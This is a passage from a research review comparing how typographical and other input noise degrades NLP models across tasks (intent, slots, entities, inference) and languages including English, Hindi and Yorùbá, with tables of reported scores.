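| misses the departure city altogether | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| finds all three slots and wrongly tags another word | 4 | 3 | 0.86 |

Finding part of a name scores worse than missing it, because the wrong stretch lowers precision and the missing correct one lowers recall.

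The best evidence for this explanation comes from studies that score both tasks on the same requests with the same errors. In the English study by Sengupta and colleagues, misspellings lowered BERT's slot F1 on ATIS by 9.1 points but its intent accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 98.8 to 97.3. On SNIPS, they lowered slot F1 by 5.1 points and intent accuracy by 0.3 points. In the paper's text, the loss in intent accuracy is given as at most 0.2 points, which doesn't match the ATIS scores, but the slot losses are far larger either way.

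Most of those misspellings were in words outside the slots, so a tagger can lose F1 even when the names are spelled correctly. It may tag a misspelled ordinary word as a slot, as XLM-R did with "uber". It may also mislabel a name when the words around it are misspelled, because those words help determine the label. In a noisy German request that Cooper Stickland and colleagues reproduce, a model labelled the correctly spelled departure airport "JFK" as the destination.

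In entity recognition, errors inside names do more harm than errors in the other words. In *MultiCoNER v2*, Fetahu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested XLM-R on 33 types of entity, such as scientists, car makers and diseases. They made one version of the test data with errors only in the names and another with errors only in the other words. Averaged over eight languages, F1 was about 0.44 with errors in the names and 0.52 with errors elsewhere.

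The main Ukrainian test set had no added noise, so it allows a comparison with clean text. XLM-R scored 0.57 on it, 0.41 with errors in the names and 0.54 with errors in the other words. The loss was about five times as large when the errors were in the names, which were the words the tagger had to find.

### When intent classification loses more

Intent classification can instead lose more than slot filling when the noise consists of correctly spelled words. Sengupta and colleagues asked people to replace words outside the slots with synonyms. On ATIS, this lowered intent accuracy by 19.8 points and slot F1 by 2.8. Paraphrasing the requests lowered intent accuracy by 18.6 points and slot F1 by 3.0.

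BERT had learned to rely on single words for the intent, so it couldn't ignore damage to those words. When "flights" became "planes", for example, it mistook a request for flights for a request for a type of aircraft. The effect was negligible on SNIPS, where the training requests use more varied wording.

Added punctuation barely changed intent accuracy on ATIS but lowered slot F1 by 8.6 points. In a request ending "to Pittsburgh .", BERT tagged the full stop as part of the city name, which made the whole slot wrong.

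Some mined test sets include synonyms and changed prepositions as well as misspellings. The gap between intent and slot losses depends partly on the mix of these changes, so a ranking of tasks based on typos may not hold for users who word their requests in unexpected ways.

### Why inference changes place

XLM-R lost 2.31 points on XNLI in the first study and 6.12 in the second, over the same six languages. As with mBERT's English scores, most of the difference seems to come from the amount of noise. Cooper Stickland and colleagues requested a noise rate of 5%, while the actual rate in Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' test sets averaged about 12%, so XLM-R lost roughly 0.5 points per 1% of words altered in both studies.

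Entity recognition changed much less between the studies. XLM-R lost 4.66 points in the first and 3.43 in the second. Inference moved ahead of it mainly because the second study added several errors to each inference pair. Its own counts of altered words show how unequal the noise was:

| Task | Altered words per input | Noise rate | XLM-R gap | Gap per altered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 3.3 | 12% | 6.12 | 1.8 |
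| Entities (WikiANN) | 0.8 | 10% | 3.43 | 4.4 |
| Intents (SNIPS) | 1.2 | 13% | 0.54 | 0.4 |

For each altered word in an input, entity recognition loses more than twice as many points as inference. The first study's rule for adding noise implies about one altered word in most inputs, so its gaps of 2.31 and 4.66 points are roughly the losses per altered word. These are close to the figures in the last column, so the two studies may agree on how much one error lowers the score.

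This calculation assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of errors, which Náplava and colleagues found roughly true for the tasks they tested. Some of the loss on inference may also come from labels that the heavier noise made wrong.

The ranking still depends on what counts as equal noise. Dividing the loss by the noise rate puts inference first, at 0.51 points per 1% of words altered, ahead of entities at 0.34 and intents at 0.04. This comparison is more useful for a company whose users make errors at a steady rate, since longer inputs then contain more errors. Dividing by the number of altered words is better for measuring how much a single error lowers a task's score.

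A study in clinical English comes closer to a fair comparison of inference and entity recognition. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, fine-tuned three models on four tasks and made at most one change to each example. The next table averages the losses over seven kinds of noise, including missing letters, keyboard slips and changed capitals:

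| Model | Entities | Inference | Relations between entities | Similarity of two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 6.1 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| ClinicalXLNet | 7.4 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| ClinicalELMo | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

Here inference lost about as much as entity recognition, and sentence similarity lost the most. The similarity scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so a point there isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy. But the results don't support a general rule that tasks with one label per input are less affected by noise.

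The difference from WikiANN may be partly because clinical entities are often long phrases, such as a description of the patients in a trial. One typo damages a smaller part of a long phrase than of a two-word name.

Inference also has less redundant information than intent classification. In "play a song by Bob Dylan", both "play" and "song" suggest the intent PlayMusic, so the model can still identify the intent if one of them is misspelled. In the XNLI pair "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave", the answer depends on comparing "stay" with "leave", so a typo in either word damages the comparison. This may be why inference loses more accuracy than intent classification, even though both tasks need only one label per example.

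### Inference in prompted models

Zhao and colleagues base their conclusion about inference on models that answer from a prompt. OLMo lost less than 10 points on XNLI even at a typo rate of 70%. On school mathematics, Qwen's score fell from around 40 to around 27 at the highest typo rate. They suggest that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

That is plausible, since one wrong step can spoil the final answer. But prompted models have lower XNLI scores than fine-tuned ones, and a model that is already close to guessing has little to lose. The scores for Gemma-3-4B with MulTypo's errors show how much this matters. The table compares typo rates of 10% and 70%, and its last column gives the loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

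| Task | Score from guessing | 10% typos | 70% typos | Points lost | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 33 | 55.83 | 43.20 | 12.6 | 56% |
| Questions about a passage (Belebele) | 25 | 76.58 | 61.85 | 14.7 | 29% |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 25 | 43.43 | 31.27 | 12.2 | 66% |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | about 0 | 53.80 | 38.80 | 15.0 | 28% |

Gemma lost slightly fewer points on inference than on mathematics, but after correcting for guessing, it lost twice as large a share on inference. On translation, which requires writing a whole sentence, it lost only 16% of its score. At least for this model, inference does not look especially robust, and tasks that require writing do not always lose the most.

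The table leaves out the loss between clean text and 10% typos, and it covers only one model in four languages. Zhao and colleagues' averages cover more models and languages, but their results do not contradict the large XNLI losses in fine-tuned models, because those models start with accuracy much further above guessing.

### Parts of speech and dictionary forms

Token-level tasks also differ in how much accuracy they lose. On Czech learners' text, Náplava and colleagues' system had an error ratio of about 8 for parts of speech and about 20 for lemmas, the dictionary forms of words.

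In the made-up phrase "two cheap flihgts", a system can tell from the last word's position and final "s" that it is a plural noun. To produce the right lemma, "flight", the system has to correct the spelling. Náplava and colleagues conclude that some tasks need only an approximate understanding of the text, while lemmatisation requires the system to correct it.

This distinction may explain more than the number of labels does. Slot labelling falls in between, since the system must label "son diego" as a city but doesn't have to spell it correctly.

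### Capital letters

Entity recognition has a weakness that typos in individual letters don't reveal. These are the full results of the lower-case test by Náplava and colleagues:

| Language | Original F1 | Lower-case F1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.68 | 49.01 | 42.67 |
| Czech | 83.07 | 50.69 | 32.38 |
| German | 82.65 | 73.61 | 9.04 |

German capitalizes all nouns, so a model trained on German has to learn other signs of a name, which it can still use in lower-case text. Lower-casing leaves spelling otherwise unchanged, yet the loss it causes in English is about nine times as large as XLM-R's loss from added errors in WikiANN.

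The loss of accuracy also depends on the training data. ATIS requests are mostly in lower case, so a slot labeller trained on them can't learn to rely on capitals, and missing capitals in users' requests would lower its accuracy only slightly.

In tests by Sengupta and colleagues, however, text entirely in capitals ruined both BERT's intent accuracy and its slot F1 on SNIPS, with slot F1 falling to 5.0. On ATIS, slot F1 fell to 22.7 and intent accuracy to 72.2%, about what a model could get by always answering *flight*. A classifier can ignore one damaged word, but it can't recover the intent when nearly every word is broken up.

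### BLOOM and Falcon on entity recognition

The two decoder models in the second study had the largest gaps on WikiANN. To compare them fairly with the others, the next table covers only English, Spanish and French:

| Model | Type | Clean F1 | Absolute gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | encoder | 87.5 | 3.6 | 4.2% |
| mBERT | encoder | 89.5 | 4.3 | 4.8% |
| mT5-13B | encoder-decoder | 49.9 | 2.3 | 4.6% |
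| Falcon-7B | decoder | 50.2 | 5.0 | 10.0% |
| BLOOM-7B | decoder | 58.1 | 8.3 | 14.3% |

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that the cause is decoders' training, in which they predict each token from the text before it. In a made-up sentence that begins "Wahsington Irving wrote", an encoder can use "Irving" to identify the misspelled word as part of a person's name. A decoder that tags each word as it reads must tag "Wahsington" before it reaches "Irving".

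The results on other tasks fit this explanation. BLOOM and Falcon lost slightly less than the encoders on XNLI, where a decoder can read both sentences before it answers. If decoders were worse at handling typos in general, they should have lost more on XNLI too.

But BLOOM lost 3.3 points more than Falcon, the other decoder, while Falcon lost only 0.7 more than mBERT. Something other than the direction of reading must therefore account for much of BLOOM's loss. The two decoders are also the only models in the study with byte-level BPE tokenisers, so the study can't separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the architecture.

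Another doubt is that the training settings on WikiANN may not have suited the decoders. All nine models used the same learning rate there, 30 times the rate used for BLOOM and Falcon on XNLI and SNIPS. The encoders still learned the task well, but the decoders scored low even on clean text. A poorly trained tagger may have low confidence in its labels for many correctly spelled names, so a typo could easily change those labels.

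One could test this explanation by giving a decoder each sentence twice and scoring only its tags for the second copy. By then it would have read the words on both sides of every name. If its loss from typos shrank to about that of an encoder, the direction of reading would be the likely cause. If the loss stayed the same, the tokeniser or the training would be a more likely cause.

### An experiment that would settle the ranking

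Researchers would need to test one well-trained model on all the tasks with the same kind of noise to settle which tasks lose most. Ideally, the tasks would also use the same sentences, as intent classification and slot filling already do in ATIS and SNIPS. Annotators could mark the names in XNLI sentence pairs so that inference and entity recognition could be tested on the same errors.

The researchers would need two noisy versions of each test set, one that alters the same number of words in every input and one that alters the same share. They should also record whether each error falls inside or outside a name or slot, because Fetahu and colleagues found a large difference between the two cases.

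People would then have to recheck the labels. Moradi and colleagues did this for four kinds of noise that often change meaning, such as deleted words and added negations. They corrected labels that no longer fit and discarded examples that no longer made sense, until they had 200 examples for each kind of noise on each dataset. Checking a sample of misspelled inference pairs in the same way would show how much of the XNLI gap comes from wrong labels.

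Accuracy and F1 also need a common scale. One option is to report, alongside the usual scores, the share of inputs for which the model gets every label right. By that measure, the "son diego" request counts as a success for the intent classifier and a failure for the slot labeller.

The loss of accuracy in entity recognition is hard to predict. WikiANN sentences are short and full of names, so a random error often falls in a name. In an inference pair of 27 words, most errors would fall outside the names, and entity recognition might lose much less accuracy than it does on WikiANN.

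## Which languages lose most

Studies also disagree about which languages lose most. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that English had the largest average gap between performance on clean and noisy input for seven of the nine models. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that English was among the most robust languages and that Bengali, Hindi, Arabic and Russian often lost far more.

These are mBERT's XNLI results from the experiments in which English did badly:

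| Language | Clean | Noisy | Absolute gap | Relative drop | Noise rate | Gap per 1% of words altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.55 | 71.94 | 10.61 | 12.9% | 14% | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 79.56 | 71.50 | 8.06 | 10.1% | 11% | 0.73 |
| French | 78.82 | 72.10 | 6.72 | 8.5% | 11% | 0.61 |
| German | 78.24 | 72.51 | 5.73 | 7.3% | 13% | 0.44 |
| Turkish | 73.37 | 68.64 | 4.73 | 6.4% | 15% | 0.32 |
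| Hindi | 69.90 | 66.93 | 2.97 | 4.2% | 9% | 0.33 |

Zhao and colleagues tested prompted models with MulTypo's keyboard errors. The next table gives average scores on clean text and at a typo rate of 10%, with the relative drop in brackets. A negative drop means the score rose.

| Language | Tasks averaged | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 56.4 → 57.5 (−2.0%) | 62.3 → 58.8 (5.6%) | 57.5 → 55.8 (3.0%) |
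| German | 5 | 53.0 → 52.2 (1.5%) | 52.9 → 50.8 (4.0%) | 40.9 → 38.3 (6.4%) |
| French | 5 | 53.6 → 52.1 (2.8%) | 54.8 → 53.0 (3.3%) | 46.3 → 43.4 (6.3%) |
| Arabic | 5 | 51.3 → 46.3 (9.7%) | 47.2 → 44.6 (5.5%) | 30.6 → 28.5 (6.9%) |
| Hindi | 5 | 45.6 → 41.3 (9.4%) | 41.0 → 36.9 (10.0%) | 26.9 → 24.6 (8.6%) |
| Russian | 4 | 57.3 → 50.5 (11.9%) | 55.0 → 52.4 (4.7%) | 41.9 → 35.3 (15.8%) |
| Bengali | 4 | 47.3 → 42.3 (10.6%) | 38.3 → 31.6 (17.5%) | 20.3 → 19.1 (5.9%) |
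| Greek | 3 | 55.3 → 55.4 (−0.2%) | 47.6 → 44.5 (6.5%) | 39.1 → 37.1 (5.1%) |

The experiments differ in their models, tasks, noise and measure of loss, so both results could be correct. It is less clear whether either reveals anything about the languages themselves.

### Starting from a higher score

Cooper Stickland and colleagues also found larger losses in English, German and French than in Hindi in several of their tests. They explain this mainly by the models' poor accuracy in Hindi even on clean text, which leaves little room for a further drop. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues accept this explanation for their own results.

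A higher starting score does not explain the larger loss in English well. If it were the whole reason, relative drops would be about equal across languages, but mBERT's is three times as large in English as in Hindi. The difference remains after correcting for guessing, since mBERT lost 22% of its advantage over guessing in English and 8% in Hindi. English and German also start only 4 points apart, yet the loss in English is nearly twice that in German.

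The entity recognition results contradict the explanation. On WikiANN, mBERT had its lowest clean F1 (84.67) and largest gap (4.80 points) in English, and its highest clean F1 (92.66) and smallest gap (2.94 points) in Turkish.

The explanation that a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose fits Hindi better than English. From mBERT to the largest mT5, clean Hindi accuracy on XNLI rose from 69.9% to 84.3%, and the gap between clean and noisy accuracy grew from 2.97 points to 5.11. In English, clean accuracy rose from 82.6% to 91.3%, but the gap halved.

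Cooper Stickland and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Their noise was less varied in Hindi, which had a much smaller dictionary of errors than German. Models may also overfit to clean text in languages with a lot of training data, but the researchers leave that idea for future work.

### More noise, or noise in more important words

In the XNLI test sets of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, English had more noise than Spanish, French or Hindi. Dividing each language's accuracy loss by its noise rate brings Spanish, at 0.73 points per 1% of words altered, almost level with English, at 0.76. But Turkish, which had the highest noise rate, lost only 0.32 points per 1%, and Hindi lost 0.33.

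The same percentage of words can be a different number of words in different languages. The XNLI pairs average 20 words in Turkish, 27 in English and 31 in Hindi, because Turkish expresses with endings much of what other languages express with separate words. English still loses the most accuracy per altered word, at 2.8 points, followed by Spanish at 2.5, French at 1.9, German at 1.7, Turkish at 1.5 and Hindi at 1.0.

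Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that the English noise hit more important words. They used spaCy, a language-processing program, to label the altered words in the four languages it supports. These are the counts for the classes that differ most:

| Altered words | English | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 4,767 | 3,302 | 1,863 | 3,927 |
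| Verbs | 4,475 | 2,240 | 2,537 | 2,227 |
| Determiners | 901 | 2,513 | 2,200 | 2,429 |
| Pronouns | 1,032 | 1,154 | 2,133 | 1,190 |
| Particles | 1,646 | 2 | 269 | 0 |
| Nouns and verbs per pair | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| mBERT's gap per altered noun or verb | 5.8 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The English test set has about twice as many altered verbs as any other. A misspelled verb can often affect whether one sentence follows from another, unlike a misspelled "the", which rarely does.

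The last row divides mBERT's gap by the number of altered nouns and verbs per pair. By that measure, English loses less than Spanish or German, so its excess loss disappears. Neither the clean score nor the noise rate could remove that excess. The check is rough because it covers only four languages and assumes that errors in other words do no harm. It also can't explain the small losses in Turkish and Hindi, for which there are no counts.

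The particles may matter too. spaCy's English model tags both "not" and "to" as particles, while its Spanish and French models usually tag negation words as adverbs. Errors in "not" would be especially harmful in an inference test, and some could make the reference label wrong. The published counts don't separate "not" from "to", so the size of this effect is unknown.

Results with other kinds of noise support the view that English lost so much because of the particular errors in WikiTypo. XLM-R lost 9.58 points in English and 5.85 in German with WikiTypo's errors, but 3.9 and 3.8 when Cooper Stickland and colleagues added their own mined errors to XNLI at a requested rate of 5% in every language. With simulated keyboard slips in WikiANN, XLM-R lost 3.40 points in English, between its losses of 3.11 in German and 4.03 in French.

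A language's rank can depend on the type of noise, as Turkish entity recognition shows. XLM-R lost 6.4 points on Turkish WikiANN with the mined errors of Cooper Stickland and colleagues, more than in any other language they tested. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, who used keyboard slips, measured a Turkish loss of 3.15 points, and only German lost less. The training data also differed, since only the second model was trained on labelled Turkish examples.

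### Larger models and Hindi

Every model in the study by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues read the same noisy sentences, so the choice of altered words can't explain differences between models. These are the XNLI gaps per 1% of words altered in English and Hindi:

| Model | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| XLM-R | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| mT5-300M | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| mT5-580M | 0.73 | 0.57 |
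| mT5-1.2B | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| mT5-3.7B | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BLOOM-7B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| mT5-13B | 0.38 | 0.57 |

English loses about twice as much accuracy as Hindi in the encoders, about the same in the middle-sized models, and less in the largest. Larger models handle errors much better in English but not in Hindi. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues note that English moves towards the average loss as models grow, but they don't adjust the losses for the amount of noise in each test set. Hindi's test set had the least noise, so the unadjusted figures don't show that Hindi comes to lose the most.

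This partly resolves the contradiction. The prompted models that Zhao and colleagues tested have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and most are far larger than mBERT and XLM-R. The evidence that English is fragile comes mainly from small encoders. A researcher who tested only the largest mT5 and adjusted for noise might conclude that Hindi is the fragile language.

The results for intent classification are similar. On SNIPS, the five mT5 models lost an average of 1.07 points in Hindi, 0.60 in English and 0.22 in Turkish, although Hindi had the lowest noise rate and Turkish the highest. The Hindi loss is weaker evidence than the XNLI results because it represents only 15 requests out of 1,400, and all the models were tested on the same requests.

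### The case against other languages

Zhao and colleagues think models are most robust in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet. Their table only partly supports this. English has the smallest relative drop in Gemma and OLMo, but in Qwen the English drop of 5.6% is larger than the drops for German, French, Russian and Arabic.

Which languages lose most also depends on the measure. In points, Qwen lost 3.5 in English, more than in any language except Bengali and Hindi. OLMo lost only 1.2 points in Bengali, its smallest loss in the eight languages, but its clean score there was 20.3, so this is another case where a model had little accuracy to lose. Gemma's gain of 1.1 points in English is also a reason to be cautious about small differences, since typos don't make questions easier.

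The averages also cover different tasks. The Greek average leaves out mathematics and exam questions, the Bengali average leaves out XNLI, and the Russian average leaves out exam questions. Greek may look robust partly because its average omits mathematics, where typos lowered accuracy a lot. Arabic and Hindi have scores for all five tasks, but their mathematics questions come from separate adaptations of an English dataset and may not match the questions in the other languages.

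The comparison of Hindi with English is the most reliable. Both languages were tested on all five tasks, and Hindi lost more accuracy than English in all three model families, whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage. Bengali lost more than English by both measures in Gemma and Qwen. Arabic did so in Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost fewer points in Arabic than in English. Raters also found MulTypo's Arabic errors no more natural than random ones, so the Arabic results are the least reliable.

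Neither the amount of training text nor the script explains the pattern alone. Gemma and OLMo lost more in Russian than in Hindi, although Russian has a great deal of text on the web. Russian and Greek both use their own alphabets, but Gemma lost 6.8 points in Russian and none in Greek. Training share alone doesn't explain the mT5 results either. Of the six languages that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested, Hindi and Turkish had the smallest shares of mT5's training data, at 1.21% and 1.93%. On XNLI, the largest mT5 lost 0.57 points per 1% of altered words in Hindi, the most of the six, and 0.23 in Turkish, the least.

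Zhao and colleagues found further support when they tested Qwen on harder mathematics, using translated AIME problems. Heavy noise lowered accuracy more in Russian and especially Bengali than in English, German or French. However, there were only 60 problems per language, so a single answer changes the score by 1.7 points.

In their translation tests, typos also did less harm when the models translated from English than into English, especially when the other language was Armenian or Georgian. One explanation is that the models read misspelled English better. But the direction also changes the output language, and a model that writes poor Armenian already scores low when translating into Armenian, so typos have less room to lower its score.

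### Hindi slot labelling

The results by language in the appendix of Cooper Stickland and colleagues look at first like more evidence that English is fragile. These are XLM-R's slot-labelling scores after fine-tuning on English requests:

| Language | Requested noise rate | MultiATIS++ clean → noisy | Gap | Relative drop | MultiSNIPS clean → noisy | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
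| English | not reported | 96.0 → 82.2 | 13.8 | 14.4% | 96.9 → 92.7 | 4.2 | 4.3% |
| German | 20% | 74.4 → 67.3 | 7.1 | 9.5% | not tested | | |
| Spanish | 10% | 73.6 → 68.2 | 5.4 | 7.3% | 72.0 → 63.3 | 8.7 | 12.1% |
| French | 10% | 70.4 → 65.6 | 4.8 | 6.8% | 66.2 → 57.7 | 8.5 | 12.8% |
| Hindi | 5% | 42.9 → 38.2 | 4.7 | 11.0% | 36.9 → 32.8 | 4.1 | 11.1% |

On the flight requests in MultiATIS++, English lost most in both points and relative terms, though at least one of that dataset's noisy scores may be wrong. On MultiSNIPS, Spanish and French lost about twice as many points as English. Hindi lost the fewest points on both datasets, but its relative drops were close to 11%, larger than those of German, Spanish and French on MultiATIS++.

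Hindi also had the lowest requested noise rate. Dividing the MultiATIS++ gaps by the requested rates gives losses of 0.94 points per 1% of requested noise for Hindi, 0.54 for Spanish, 0.48 for French and 0.36 for German. By this measure Hindi's loss is the largest of the four, although its undivided gap is the smallest.

That adjustment probably goes too far, because setting the noise rate at 5% or 10% produces nearly the same amount of noise in short requests. If most requests were short, Hindi had about as much noise as Spanish and French, and its gap was about the same as theirs. Whether this is right depends on how many words actually changed in each language, which Cooper Stickland and colleagues don't report. They aimed to find a realistic rate for each language, and such rates are better suited to testing each language on its own than to ranking them.

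Losses are also hard to interpret when a model scores low on clean text. mBERT's slot F1 on Hindi MultiSNIPS fell from 14.5 on clean text to 13.0 on noisy text. Because the model fails at the task even without noise, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of Hindi typos from this 1.5-point loss.

### Accents and tone marks

Writing systems also differ in which errors are possible. Many Czechs leave out accents when they write informally, an error with no real counterpart in English. Náplava and colleagues found that leaving out accents only as often as writers did in their collections of corrected writing made their system about 7% less accurate at identifying the dictionary forms of Czech words. Removing every accent did much more damage, although the system used a version of BERT that ignores accents, which they had expected to protect it. The system did better than a version without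 BERT, but another part of it still read the accented letters.

In Yorùbá, a language of more than 40 million speakers, marks show tone and distinguish vowels. "Ògún" is a deity, "ogun" is war and "ogún" is twenty. People often omit the marks because their keyboards make them hard to type. Adebambo, in *Robust Yorùbá Named Entity Recognition through Simple Mixed Training*, fine-tuned XLM-R on MasakhaNER 2.0, an entity-recognition dataset for African languages, and then removed all the marks from the Yorùbá test set:

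| Training data | Clean F1 | F1 without marks | F1 with English words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| original sentences | 83.2 | 58.4 | 83.4 |
| original sentences and copies without marks | 85.4 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

The gap of 24.8 points is several times as large as any XLM-R gap on WikiANN, but the noise is also far heavier because it affects every marked word. The gap was largest for dates and names of people. Adding unmarked copies of the training sentences reduced the overall gap to 1.2 points. The tokeniser still split the unmarked words differently, but the model had learned to label them.

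The small rise in the clean score may come from doubling the number of training examples, and Adebambo reports only one run of each model. Neither could explain a recovery of nearly 26 points on unmarked text. The experiment suggests that XLM-R did badly mainly because it had learned the task from marked text, not because names are too hard to identify in unmarked Yorùbá due to its ambiguity.

Translation results in *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) give this weaker support. Systems trained on Yorùbá with and without diacritical marks both scored 14.0 BLEU when translating into English, once their training data included text from the same domain as the test. The comparison was inconclusive with other training data, and 14.0 is a low score.

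Adding marks can also lower accuracy. Farsi writers normally leave out short vowels, although marks for them exist. Altıntaş and colleagues tested text with these optional marks, along with errors such as "é" for "è" in Italian. Average accuracy in this group of tests fell by 44%, about twice the loss from typos and other noise in languages other than English. Farsi with vowel marks is correct, but the models' training data probably contained little of it.

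### Joined characters and phonetic typing

Hindi's script, Devanagari, joins consonants that have no vowel between them. A computer stores स्कूल ("school") as five characters, including a sign that joins the first two consonants. In the error सकउल, which Cooper Stickland and colleagues reproduce, the joining sign is missing and a separate vowel letter replaces the vowel sign. WikiTypo's limit of one edit would exclude this error because it involves two. A test set built under that limit can therefore leave out mistakes that Hindi writers make, while most slips in English words involve only one edit.

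Noise in Chinese needs a different unit, because leaving out one Latin letter when typing pinyin can replace a whole character. One error that Cooper Stickland and colleagues collected is 例出 for 列出 ("list"), where the first character is *lì* instead of *liè*. Neither MulTypo nor WikiTypo covers Chinese, which has so far been largely absent from the debate about which languages lose most. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* notes that READIN, the collection of retyped Chinese sentences by Si and colleagues, also includes speech-recognition errors, but a Chinese dataset alone can't be used to rank Chinese against other languages.

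### Typos in Yorùbá questions

Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, compared noisy Yorùbá with noisy English directly. They wrote 50 questions, some about Yorùbá culture and some about general knowledge, and made 48 noisy versions of each. The noise altered 10% to 40% of the characters by adding letters, replacing them with neighbouring keys, swapping them or mixing these errors with symbols such as "3" for "e". Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated how well each answer showed an understanding of the question, on a scale from 1 to 5:

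| Model | Understanding at 10% noise | Understanding at 40% noise | Refusals at 10% | Refusals at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.9 | 2.3 | 0.7% | 59.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 2.2 | 0.4% | 38.1% |

Replacing letters did the most harm and inserting them the least. Gemini's ratings stayed high as noise increased in English translations of the same questions. This comparison is better evidence of a language difference than an average over unrelated datasets, because the questions and the rule for adding noise are the same.

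However, the large losses came at noise levels that few users would reach. Altering 40% of characters puts an error in about 92% of five-letter words. At the 10% level, which is worse than most typing, all three models still understood the Yorùbá questions almost perfectly. The English comparison covers only Gemini, which also did the rating. Okewunmi and colleagues didn't test missing tone marks separately, so the entity-recognition results are more relevant to a Yorùbá user who types carefully but leaves out the marks.

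As of 2026, there has still been little testing of low-resource languages with noisy input. Mahesh and colleagues compared taggers in eleven Indian languages but used only clean text, and Zhao and colleagues tested Tamil on only two of their five tasks.

### What a fair comparison needs

To rank languages fairly, a researcher would start with translations of the same sentences and add noise to the same words in each. In the XNLI pair "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave", for example, the researcher could misspell the word for "leave" in every language. That would match both the amount of noise and the classes of the altered words across languages. Because translations differ in length, the researcher would have to report both the number of altered words per sentence and the noise rate.

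Native speakers should check that the errors are ones people make in that language and that the labels still fit. They should also decide what counts as one error, because a missing joining sign in Hindi and a wrong character in Chinese have no exact English equivalents.

The model would need the same amount of training text in each language, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. No large public model meets this condition, so a researcher would have to train one. Altıntaş and colleagues came close with TokSuite. Their models had equal numbers of training tokens in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, and native speakers altered translations of the same questions.

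English had more than twice as much training data as any of the other four languages, so its smaller average loss from noise can't be fairly compared with theirs. The study also used only 40 questions, and the annotators didn't match the number of altered words across languages. A larger study with English training data cut to the same share as the others would directly test whether English is robust because of its spelling and grammar or because models are trained on so much of it.
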